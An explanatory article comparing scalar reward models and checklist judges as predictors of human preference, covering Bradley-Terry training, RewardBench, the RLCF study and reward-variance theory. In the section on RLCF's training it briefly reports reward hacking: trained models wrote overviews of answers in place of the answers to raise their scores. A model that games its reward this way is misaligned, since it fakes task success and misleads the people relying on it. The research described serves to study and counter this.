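# Reward models and checklists as predictors of human preference between language-model answers

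## How reward models and checklists score an answer

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often need to know which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A program can sometimes decide this, for example when a maths problem has one correct result. No program can do so for an email, an explanation or a piece of advice, so developers usually judge these by which answer people prefer. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers score answers automatically. They use the scores to pick the best of several drafts, to filter training data and to guide a model's training.

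A *scalar reward model* is a language model that developers retrain on human comparisons so that it gives each answer a single number, with a higher number meaning that people are more likely to prefer the answer. A *checklist* is a list of explicit criteria for one instruction. A language model or a small program marks the answer on each criterion, and the marks are combined into a total. Many papers use the word *rubric* instead, often for a checklist with weights or graded criteria. Both methods give each answer one score, so researchers can use either to predict which of two answers a person will choose and count how often the prediction is right.

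### Learning a score from preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a label showing which answer someone preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected such pairs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded at least roughly 200,000 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

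A preference label records which answer the labeler chose, but not why. The labeler may have chosen it because it was clearer or because it was longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards a wrong answer for sounding confident.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through the next step. Write each strength as exp(r), where r can be any number, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)). The result is the form that reward models use:

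P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap of zero between the two scores gives a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Training starts from an existing language model. Developers replace the layer that outputs words with a small one that outputs a single number, usually computed from the model's internal state at the end of the answer. The model scores both answers in a pair, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce this loss:

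loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the preferred answer already scores well above the other, and large when the model ranks them in the wrong order. The correction equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the human choice, so pairs that it already ranks correctly with confidence barely change the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

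The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a reward of 3.1 has no meaning on its own, and an answer that scores 3.1 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2.4 on another. The score also combines many people's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on which evaluators the developers sampled and how the loss combines the evaluators' choices.

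Some scalar reward models take both answers as input together instead of scoring each alone, but this seems to make little difference. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained both versions on the same data and found that their results differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on creative writing, maths and code.

### Marking an answer against a checklist

A basic checklist judge needs no preference labels. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) describe a full three-step version in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*.

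*Writing the criteria.* A language model turns the instruction into yes/no questions that an acceptable answer must satisfy, and gives each an importance weight from 0 to 100. Researchers call this a self-generated checklist. For the instruction "Translate to Spanish: Hello how are you doing?", the two questions were whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation, and both had a weight of 100.

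The large language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist question separately. It does this 25 times per question, and the researchers average the results. Language models are bad at counting letters and commas, so when code can check a criterion exactly, a model also writes a short program to do so. The researchers convert the program's yes or no to 100 or 0 and average it with Qwen's score.

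*Combining.* The total is a weighted average:

total = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the same sum without the division. Dividing doesn't change the order of two answers scored on the same checklist. The answer with the higher total is the predicted favourite.

Other checklists mark answers differently. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish "atomic" rubrics, where each criterion gets a yes or no, from "analytic" ones, which grade each dimension of quality on a scale. Shan and Shao note that yes/no marks are easy to add up but coarse. A compromise is to ask the model for a yes or no and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the mark.

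The quality of the marks depends heavily on the model that gives them. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models of several sizes mark the same answers against the same criteria, and used verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. When the models wrote out their verdicts, weighted accuracy rose from 37% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 89% for the largest, with 8 billion. The 37% is worse than coin flips, perhaps because verdicts in the wrong format did not count. Accuracy also depended on how the researchers obtained the mark, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 52% with written verdicts and 77% when they compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". GPT-4o is not a perfect reference either. In a manual audit of 600 of its verdicts, weighted agreement was about 91%, and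 the disagreements clustered in soft criteria such as completeness and clarity.

### The holistic judge as a control

The model that applies a checklist may be many times larger than the scalar reward model it is compared with, and it may never have been trained on the preference labels that the reward model learned from. If it predicts human preferences more accurately, the reason could be the checklist or the larger model.

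A third method, the *holistic judge*, separates these explanations. It is a language model prompted to score or compare whole answers without a checklist. Running the same model with and without the list shows what the list adds. Viswanathan and colleagues ran this control by having the same Qwen model, with a nearly identical prompt, give each answer 25 overall scores from 0 to 100. On the Spanish translation, it gave 100 both to a correct answer and to a garbled one that mixed several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct answer 95.2 and the garbled one 0. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their argument, so it shows how a checklist can help but is weak evidence of how often one does.

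Holistic judging became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They described two main forms of judging, pairwise, where the judge sees both answers and picks one, and pointwise (which they call single answer grading), where it scores each answer alone. For some questions, such as maths problems, they also gave the judge a reference solution.

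In pairwise comparison, unlike pointwise scoring, the order of the answers can change the verdict. When two very similar answers were swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Those models are long out of date, but it is still useful to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Training on preference labels can matter more than the form of the judge. Ye and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a holistic judge on the same labels, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They compared both with GPT-4o, which was prompted but not trained on the labels. The figures are the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked the same way as the human annotators.

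| Method | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Scalar reward model (pointwise) | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Trained holistic judge | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

On creative writing, where taste presumably matters most, the two trained models beat the much stronger GPT-4o by 14 and 17 points but differed from each other by only 3. The training and test pairs came from the same company's collections, which helps a trained model. Still, a comparison between an untrained checklist judge and a trained reward model could easily show a gap this large for reasons unrelated to checklists.

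### One pair of answers, scored both ways

Suppose someone asks for a short email that turns down a meeting and suggests another date. A scalar reward model scores two drafts, giving 3.1 to A and 2.4 to B. The gap is 0.7, and sigmoid(0.7) is 0.67, so the model predicts a 67% chance that a person will prefer A. If this pair were in the training data, the loss would be 0.40 if the labeler had chosen A and 1.10 if the labeler had chosen B. In the second case, training would push the two scores towards each other.

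A checklist for the same request might have three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the email decline the meeting? | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Does it suggest another date? | 75 | 80 | 90 |
| Is the tone friendly? | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| **Weighted total** | | **82.2** | **78.9** |

The weighted average for answer A is (100 × 95 + 75 × 80 + 50 × 60) / 225, or 82.2. The checklist also predicts that people will prefer A.

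Now suppose the list's writer had not thought of tone. With only the other two criteria, A gets 88.6 and B gets 90.0, so the prediction flips to B even though the emails are the same. In this case, including tone matters more than its exact weight, since any weight above 12.5 puts A ahead.

Yes/no marks lose more information. If every mark of 50 or above counts as a yes, both emails pass the two remaining criteria and tie at 100. The checklist then can't predict which one a person would prefer, even though that person might have a clear favourite.

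If friendlier answers tended to win in a reward model's training pairs, its score will probably reflect friendliness, even if nobody listed tone as a criterion. But the scores 3.1 and 2.4 don't show whether tone, length or something else produced the gap. A checklist shows which items produced its total, though its 3.3-point lead can be converted into a probability only after someone fits checklist totals to human choices.

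An example from Viswanathan and colleagues shows the same contrast with real scores. For an instruction to write a sentence with the word "dense", the judge model gave two acceptable sentences about a forest checklist scores of 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork-27B, a scalar reward model, gave them 33.1 and 8.0. The researchers consider the reward model oversensitive, which is a reasonable complaint about a training signal. But the large gap might correctly predict human preference, and we can't tell without human votes on the two sentences.

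### Preference accuracy and RewardBench

The standard measure is *preference accuracy*, the share of preference pairs in which a method ranks the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a reward model's scores of 3.1 and 2.4 count the same as 3.1 and −5. Researchers also need a rule for ties and must accept some noise in the labels.

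RewardBench is the best-known set of pairs for this purpose. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. A method gets a pair right if it scores the "chosen" answer above the "rejected" one. In most of the 2,985 pairs, these labels come from how the researchers put the pair together, not from someone choosing between the answers.

| Section | Pairs | Where the labels come from |
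|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 290 pairs set a stronger model's answer against a weaker model's. In 68, GPT-4 had scored one answer 9 or 10 and the other 5 or less. |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 319 pairs contain an answer built to mislead a judge. 100 come from human-preference datasets, after editing. In 37, GPT-4 had scored one answer 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6. |
| Safety | 740 | In 490 pairs the right response is a refusal or another harmless answer. In 250 the prompt only sounds dangerous, and the right response is to help. |
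| Reasoning | 1,431 | 984 pairs set correct code against code with a bug. 447 set a reference maths solution against a model's wrong one. |

People did check the data. For example, the RewardBench team threw out about 10% of the candidate pairs built on GPT-4's scores. But checking that a label is defensible is different from choosing the answer one likes better.

Even the 100 pairs with human origins are unusual. They come from LLMBar, a test set that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. The researchers wanted pairs in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better, so they edited or dropped any pair where the original label seemed to reflect only personal taste. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of LLMBar's labels, compared with 66% and 63% in two earlier sets of ordinary human preferences. But these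 changes also removed much of what was subjective, which makes the pairs less useful for studying preference.

Lambert and colleagues also collected about 17,000 pairs from older datasets, mostly with human labels, and kept them separate from the four main sections as "Prior Sets". One 2024 reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored 99.4% on Chat, one of the main sections, but 74.9% on Prior Sets. A high score on the main sections is therefore weak evidence that a method predicts human choices equally well.

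The benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), focuses even more on correctness. In most of its tasks, a method must pick the one right answer from four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Most of the prompts come from real users, but the researchers chose to test accuracy and avoid preference labels, which they consider subjective.

### Predicting a choice, checking an instruction, training a model

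The question is whether reward models or checklists more often give the higher score to whichever of two answers a person picked. A direct test needs pairs of answers labeled with people's choices, and every method must score the same pairs. To credit any advantage to the checklist itself, the test also needs a holistic judge that runs on the same model as the checklist judge.

Zeng and colleagues point out that people, like language models, often favor an answer with a more engaging tone even when the duller one did what the prompt asked. When people choose the more engaging answer in such a pair, a checklist that correctly marks which answer followed the instruction will predict the wrong choice.

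A reward model can rank test pairs well and still give poor results when used to train a language model. Malik and colleagues found that training results can drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained come from different model families, so picking the reward model with the highest benchmark score does not guarantee a well-trained model.

Papers sometimes conflate how well a scoring method works in training with how accurately it predicts preferences. Chen and colleagues write that splitting instructions into checklist items "consistently outperforms scalar reward models", citing Viswanathan and colleagues. The main evidence in Viswanathan and colleagues' paper concerns training, where checklists gave more consistent gains. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench, the specialised reward models did better overall.

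## Checklist scores against two leading reward models on RewardBench

Viswanathan and colleagues tested checklists as predictors of human preference on RewardBench, where the checklists scored lower than reward models in seven of eight comparisons. The title of their paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, refers to training.

### Criteria drawn from failed answers

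The researchers call their method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). They tried two ways of writing the criteria. In the *direct* method, a language model reads the instruction and lists what a good answer needs. This is simple, but the list may only restate the instruction piece by piece. In the *candidate-based* method, four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction first. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads their answers, which vary in quality, lists the ways they could fail, and gives each criterion its importance weight.

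Suppose the instruction is to plan three days in Rome without museums. A direct checklist would probably include questions about whether the plan covers three days and leaves out museums. If one of the small models wrote a plan that went back and forth across the city, a candidate-based checklist could also include a question about whether the route makes sense.

The researchers compared the two methods on InFoBench, a set of 500 instructions with explicit requirements. GPT-4o preferred the candidate-based checklist for 51% of the instructions and the direct one for 41%. When the researchers judged 50 of the easier instructions by hand, they preferred the candidate-based checklist 56% to 38%. They also found that its items were much more likely to cover a single aspect of quality each. It is less clear whether the candidate-based checklist was more comprehensive, since the researchers rated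 it higher (82 to 74) but GPT-4o rated it lower (65 to 69). Coverage matters for prediction because one missing criterion can change which answer scores higher.

The researchers created WildChecklists by using the candidate-based method to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They prompted the model to write a checking program, such as one that tests whether a text contains Arabic letters, only if it was completely sure that the code would be exact.

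Most of the computing time went to having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mark each criterion repeatedly. This took 92 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips when each criterion got 25 marks, and 40 hours when each got five. Models trained on scores from five marks did about as well on two instruction-following benchmarks but improved less consistently on a third.

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. This looked like *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In response, the researchers added one universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It covers whether the answer addresses the request directly, without off-topic material, and whether its tone suits the context. This is a fairly broad judgment, so even these checklists are slightly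 holistic.

### Results of the prediction test

The two reward models date from 2024. Skywork-27B is built on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and combines scores for several qualities into a single number. In July 2025, Skywork-27B ranked fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard and ArmoRM ranked 24th. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ranked correctly, and the last column is the simple average of the four sections.

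| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-27B | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |
| Checklist | 90.0 | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 82.7 |

The checklist's only win was against ArmoRM on Chat Hard, where it ranked about 18 more of the 456 pairs correctly, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Elsewhere it made far more mistakes than either reward model. On Chat, it got about 36 of the 358 pairs wrong, compared with 14 for Skywork-27B and 11 for ArmoRM. On Reasoning, its error rate was 11.5%, compared with 1.9% for Skywork-27B and 2.7% for ArmoRM.

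The checklist scored worst on Safety. The right response in that section is often a refusal, but a checklist drawn from a dangerous request will tend to ask whether the answer did what the user wanted, which a refusal does not. Viswanathan and colleagues say they did not design RLCF to replace safety training, so it is reasonable to look at the other three sections separately. Without Safety, the averages are 94.7 for Skywork-27B, 90.3 for ArmoRM and 86.4 for the checklist. The checklist's gap to ArmoRM halves, but the order stays the same.

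Direct leakage of RewardBench prompts into the training data is unlikely to explain Skywork-27B's scores. The paper names the model's first release, whose training data included 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. But the four scores in the table match those Skywork lists for the second release, which the company trained after removing these pairs.

The benchmark may still have helped Skywork indirectly. Skywork reports that its method of filtering safety data improved Safety while largely preserving performance on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. Those are the names of RewardBench's sections, so the developers evidently monitored the benchmark while choosing their data. They also used ArmoRM's scores to select some of the training pairs, so the two reward models are not fully independent.

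The paper's introduction describes checklist scores as well correlated with human preference judgments and comparable to many reward models. The comparison is fair if it includes weaker reward models. RewardBench alone can't establish the correlation with human judgments, because most of its labels come from how its makers constructed the pairs.

### Checklists from the prompt alone

For RewardBench, the researchers wrote the checklists directly, without looking at any sampled answers, so the test didn't measure the candidate-based checklists that they used in their main training experiments. Those might have predicted human preference better, and they seemed to work better in training. On one benchmark, the model satisfied every constraint in 75.3% of cases when it learned from candidate-based checklists, compared with 72.8% when it learned from direct ones.

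A small later test showed no such advantage in prediction. In *AutoChecklist*, Zhou and Tan (2026) present a software library that reimplements several published checklist methods. They tested a direct method and a candidate-based one on 100 RewardBench pairs, with GPT-5 mini writing the checklists and GPT-5 marking the answers.

| Checklist | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower |
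|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Candidate-based | 70 | 14 | 16 |

If a tie counts as half a correct prediction, the direct checklists score 82.5% and the candidate-based ones 77.0%. With only 100 pairs, the difference is too small to show that direct checklists are better. Zhou and Tan also used yes/no marks, which produce more ties than averages of 25 marks from 0 to 100. But if sampled answers greatly improved a checklist's predictions, the candidate-based checklists would probably have scored at least slightly higher than the direct ones.

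More seriously, the original test includes no holistic judge, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the checklist and how much to the model that applied it. Viswanathan and colleagues used such a judge in their training experiments but didn't report its accuracy on RewardBench.

### What happened in training

The training experiments included a holistic judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each WildChat instruction, and the judge scored both. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected".

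They then trained the same model on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They repeated the procedure with checklists, each reward model and the holistic judge.

The trained models were tested on five benchmarks. IFEval checks constraints that a program can verify, such as the number of paragraphs. The FollowBench figures below give the share of answers that satisfied every constraint, and the InFoBench figures give the share of requirements satisfied. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model compares the trained model's answers to ordinary user requests with a GPT-4 model's answers, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins. The second number in those columns is corrected for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

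| Source of the labels | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 / 42.8 | 33.5 / 36.2 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 / 48.4 | 36.2 / 37.1 |
| Skywork-27B | 76.4 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 / 50.3 | 44.8 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 / 46.4 | 37.6 / 38.1 |
| Holistic judge | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 / 44.4 | 28.8 / 33.4 |

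(The paper prints 76.0 for Skywork-27B on IFEval, but the four scores behind that average come to 76.4.)

The checklist was the only source of labels that improved the model on all five benchmarks. It did better than Skywork-27B by 5.8 points on FollowBench and by about 2 points on IFEval and InFoBench. The IFEval results varied between training runs, so the researchers warn against reading much into small differences there.

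Skywork-27B beat the checklist on the other two benchmarks, by 0.5 points on Arena-Hard and 8.6 on AlpacaEval. ArmoRM also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval. Correcting for length cuts Skywork-27B's AlpacaEval lead to 4.4 points, so longer answers probably explain some of that lead but can't easily explain all of it. On Arena-Hard, correcting for style increases its lead to 1.9 points.

The checklist did better on benchmarks that score whether an answer meets stated requirements, and Skywork-27B did better on those where a judge chooses between whole answers. InFoBench, for example, scores answers much as a checklist does. Training a model on one checklist and testing it on another gives the checklist an advantage, though the test is still legitimate because users want their requirements met. The two benchmarks closest to a human choosing an answer favour the reward model, which agrees with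 the result of the prediction test.

On FollowBench, checklist training produced its largest gain over the starting model on "content" constraints, which limit what a valid answer may contain. One example is a question about how the US Federal Reserve might respond to strong economic data when setting interest rates, with the added instruction that the answer should consider inflation. The model satisfied 66.4% of content constraints after checklist training, up from 60.0%, while training with Skywork-27B lowered the figure to 52.8%. The researchers suspect that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole instruction, while other kinds of feedback let it neglect parts.

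The paper's best evidence for checklists is the comparison with the holistic judge. Both methods used the same Qwen model to score answers, but the model trained with checklists did better on every benchmark, by 3 to 8 points on the uncorrected scores. The programs account for only part of the gain. Without them, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 73.8, still 3.5 points above the score with the holistic judge. This is good reason to think that checklists improve a judge's training labels, but it doesn't show that they improve its predictions of human preference.

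The conference version of the paper reports that RLCF also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. All of these models are old and small by current standards.

### Why accuracy is not enough for training

Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the reward models they tested were more accurate than checklist scores on RewardBench but generally worse for training. They cite two other papers that found a weak link between accuracy and usefulness for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation.

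Their work concerns *policy gradient* methods, which differ from DPO. The language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The language model learns from the differences between scores, so if all the answers it is likely to write get nearly the same score, it has almost nothing to learn from, even if the scores rank the answers correctly.

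Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

Both averages cover the answers the language model writes to a prompt, so common answers count more than rare ones. Preference accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a language model nearly always writes one of four answers, each equally often. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Another scores them 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the second has a reward variance 100 times smaller. Stretching the second model's whole scale might not be possible, because it may already give scores near the bottom to terrible answers that the language model hardly ever writes.

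The main theorem gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance were 100 times smaller on every prompt and nothing else changed, the minimum would be about 4.6 times as long.

A second theorem covers a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. Training this model can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, but fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if that reward model scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

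The researchers then tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM's scores in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs. Some pairs contained Pythia's own answers, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by various models. They also built a reward model that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

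| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models. Across the experiment, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the researchers deliberately included an accurate reward model that improved Pythia slowly.

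Accuracy still mattered, since a measure that combined it with variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. When training continued for long enough with an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In another experiment, training with a public reward model that had high variance but low accuracy produced the largest rise in that model's own scores, but not the best language model.

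Malik and colleagues similarly conclude from practice that benchmark accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but not a guarantee of it. Accuracy is a reliable guide for picking the best of several drafts, where only the ranking matters. For policy gradient training, they advise developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and adapt it to their own setup, since the finished model may not suit that setup. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with training results among the top models of the time.

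### Does reward variance explain the checklist's advantage?

The theorems of Razin and colleagues probably don't apply here, because they cover policy gradient training and Viswanathan and colleagues trained with DPO. DPO doesn't use the scores themselves, so once a pair has its "chosen" and "rejected" labels, a gap of 1 point has the same effect as a gap of 50. Razin and colleagues leave the role of accuracy in other training methods to future work.

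The size of the gap did matter earlier, when the researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps. The two adequate sentences with the word "dense" show how this could affect the result. Skywork-27B and the checklist judge both scored the same sentence higher, so they would produce the same label. But Skywork-27B's gap between them was 25.1 points, almost as large as its 25.5-point gap between the correct Spanish translation and the garbled one. The checklist's gaps were 0.7 for the "dense" sentences and 95.2 for the translations.

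A filter based on the checklist would therefore keep the translation pair and probably drop the "dense" pair. A filter based on Skywork-27B would treat the two pairs as about equally informative, so the training data might include a pair in which both sentences are fine. The trained model could then learn fine points of style at the expense of following instructions.

This explanation is plausible, but two hand-picked examples can't show how often it holds. The choice of filter also generally seems to matter little. When the researchers selected pairs by difference in total checklist score instead of largest difference on one criterion, the results barely changed unless they discarded most of the data.

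The training results are also hard to reconcile with low reward variance, which should make a language model learn slowly. Training with Skywork-27B raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 11.3 points, while training with the checklist raised it by 2.7. So the model learned a lot from Skywork-27B's labels, and some of what it learned made it worse at meeting detailed constraints.

Reward variance matters more when developers use checklists for policy gradient training, which Viswanathan and colleagues did not try. If every answer a model writes passes every yes/no item, all the scores are equal and the variance is zero. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues turn checklists into rewards with discriminative variance weighting, which presumably gives more weight to items that some answers pass and others fail.

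Simpler checklists can also be useful for training. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), policy gradient training with direct checklists raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 17.3 to 24.0, or from 16.7 to 18.8 after correction for length. The checklist scores evidently varied enough for the model to learn from them, but we can't tell from this result whether a scalar reward model would have done better.

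Another possible explanation is the mismatch between model families that Malik and colleagues warn about. Skywork-27B comes from the Gemma family and ArmoRM from the Llama family, while the model in training and the checklist judge were both Qwen models. But the holistic judge, the same Qwen model as the checklist judge, produced the worst results of the four on IFEval, InFoBench and AlpacaEval, so sharing a family with the model in training was not enough. The same comparison makes it unlikely that the checklist outperformed the others only because its judge had 72 billion parameters.

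A better explanation may be that RewardBench's pairs differ from those the judge saw in training. Many RewardBench pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, or correct code against code with a bug. In training, the judge chose between two answers by the same model, which are often closer in quality. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback pairs and the least accurate on Pythia's own answers. Skywork-27B could have a similar weakness on answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but this is a guess, because Viswanathan and colleagues report no accuracy figures for pairs of that model's answers.

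It is also possible that Skywork-27B predicted preferences well on those pairs too, and that following its predictions made the model worse at FollowBench. People may prefer a fluent, detailed answer that misses one of five constraints. A model trained on that preference would win more comparisons on AlpacaEval and fail more often on a benchmark that requires all five, which is roughly what happened. Researchers could test this by asking people to pick the better answer in a few hundred of the training pairs and counting how often each judge agreed with their choices.

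## Giving a checklist to a prompted judge

The RewardBench test by Viswanathan and colleagues did not show whether a checklist helps or hurts a judge's predictions. Other researchers have tested this by having one model judge the same answers with and without a checklist. The benefit depends on how a model writes the checklist, how the marks are turned into a verdict, and whether the labels record which answer followed the instruction or which one people preferred.

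### TICK and its yes/no questions

*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) presented one of the early methods, TICK, which prompts directly for a checklist of yes/no questions that a judge then answers for each response. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) later tested TICK's prompt against others. It reports that the prompt includes several examples and limits the list to between two and eight questions.

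With TICK, the judge's verdicts exactly matched human preferences 52.2% of the time, up from 46.4% when it scored answers directly. Exact agreement is probably a stricter measure than the preference accuracy used in earlier tests, which may explain why these figures are lower. The labels probably had more than two options, such as ties or degrees of preference, since one of the rates is below 50%. If so, guessing would score well below 50%.

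Cook and colleagues also had models use their own checklists to improve their answers. Revising answers with the checklists raised scores on the reasoning tasks of LiveBench, a general benchmark, by 7.8 points. Using the checklists to pick the best of several drafts raised scores on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, by 6.3 points.

### Six kinds of checklist and eight judges

Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether a judge needs a checklist every time. They had GPT-4o write six kinds of checklist for each instruction. The last column of the table gives the average number of items for the pairwise task.

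| Checklist | How GPT-4o wrote it | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Precise yes/no questions that stay close to the instruction | 4.6 |
| Specify | The same, but with likely answers in mind, such as the exact height of Mount Everest | 5.1 |
| Half length | Half as many items as the baseline | 2.3 |
| Extra length | 1.5 times as many items as the baseline | 7.0 |
| Self-refine | GPT-4o rates and criticizes the baseline list, then rewrites it | 4.6 |
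| TICK | TICK's prompt without its examples, which the original paper did not specify | 4.9 |

The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the pairwise task, they picked the better answer in 885 pairs from LLMBar, including processed versions of three older datasets. In the direct scoring task, they rated 250 answers from InFoBench from 1 to 5. These were five models' answers to 50 instructions, and three experts had already rated each answer.

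The judge wrote out its reasons before giving a verdict when it had no checklist, and first marked each item yes, no or not applicable when it had one. Every judge repeated each evaluation ten times, and in the pairwise task it was given the answers five times in each order. The majority vote decided the winner, and a 5–5 split counted as half a correct prediction.

The ten votes also show how consistent the judge is. Furuhashi and colleagues used this to apply checklists selectively, giving the judge a list only when enough of its votes went to the less popular answer. They tried thresholds from one vote to five. A 7–3 split, for example, would trigger the checklist at a threshold of three but not four. In direct scoring, they based the decision on the standard deviation of the ten scores.

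In the pairwise task, tests of selective use found statistically significant differences in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. The table shows their uneven spread and the best and worst options for each judge.

| Judge | Significant differences | Best option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 | Specify | Self-refine |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 of 6 | Self-refine | No checklist |
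| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 6 | Self-refine | Half length |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 of 6 | Half or extra length | No checklist |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 of 6 | Specify | No checklist |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 of 6 | TICK | No checklist |
| Ministral-8B | 0 of 6 | TICK | No checklist |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 6 | TICK | No checklist |

If selective use made no difference, two or three of the 48 tests would probably look significant by chance, so 20 significant results are good evidence of a real effect for some judges. But the researchers tried all five thresholds on the same pairs, and someone who had to choose a threshold in advance might gain less. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the judge has to evaluate every pair several times to determine whether that pair needs a checklist.

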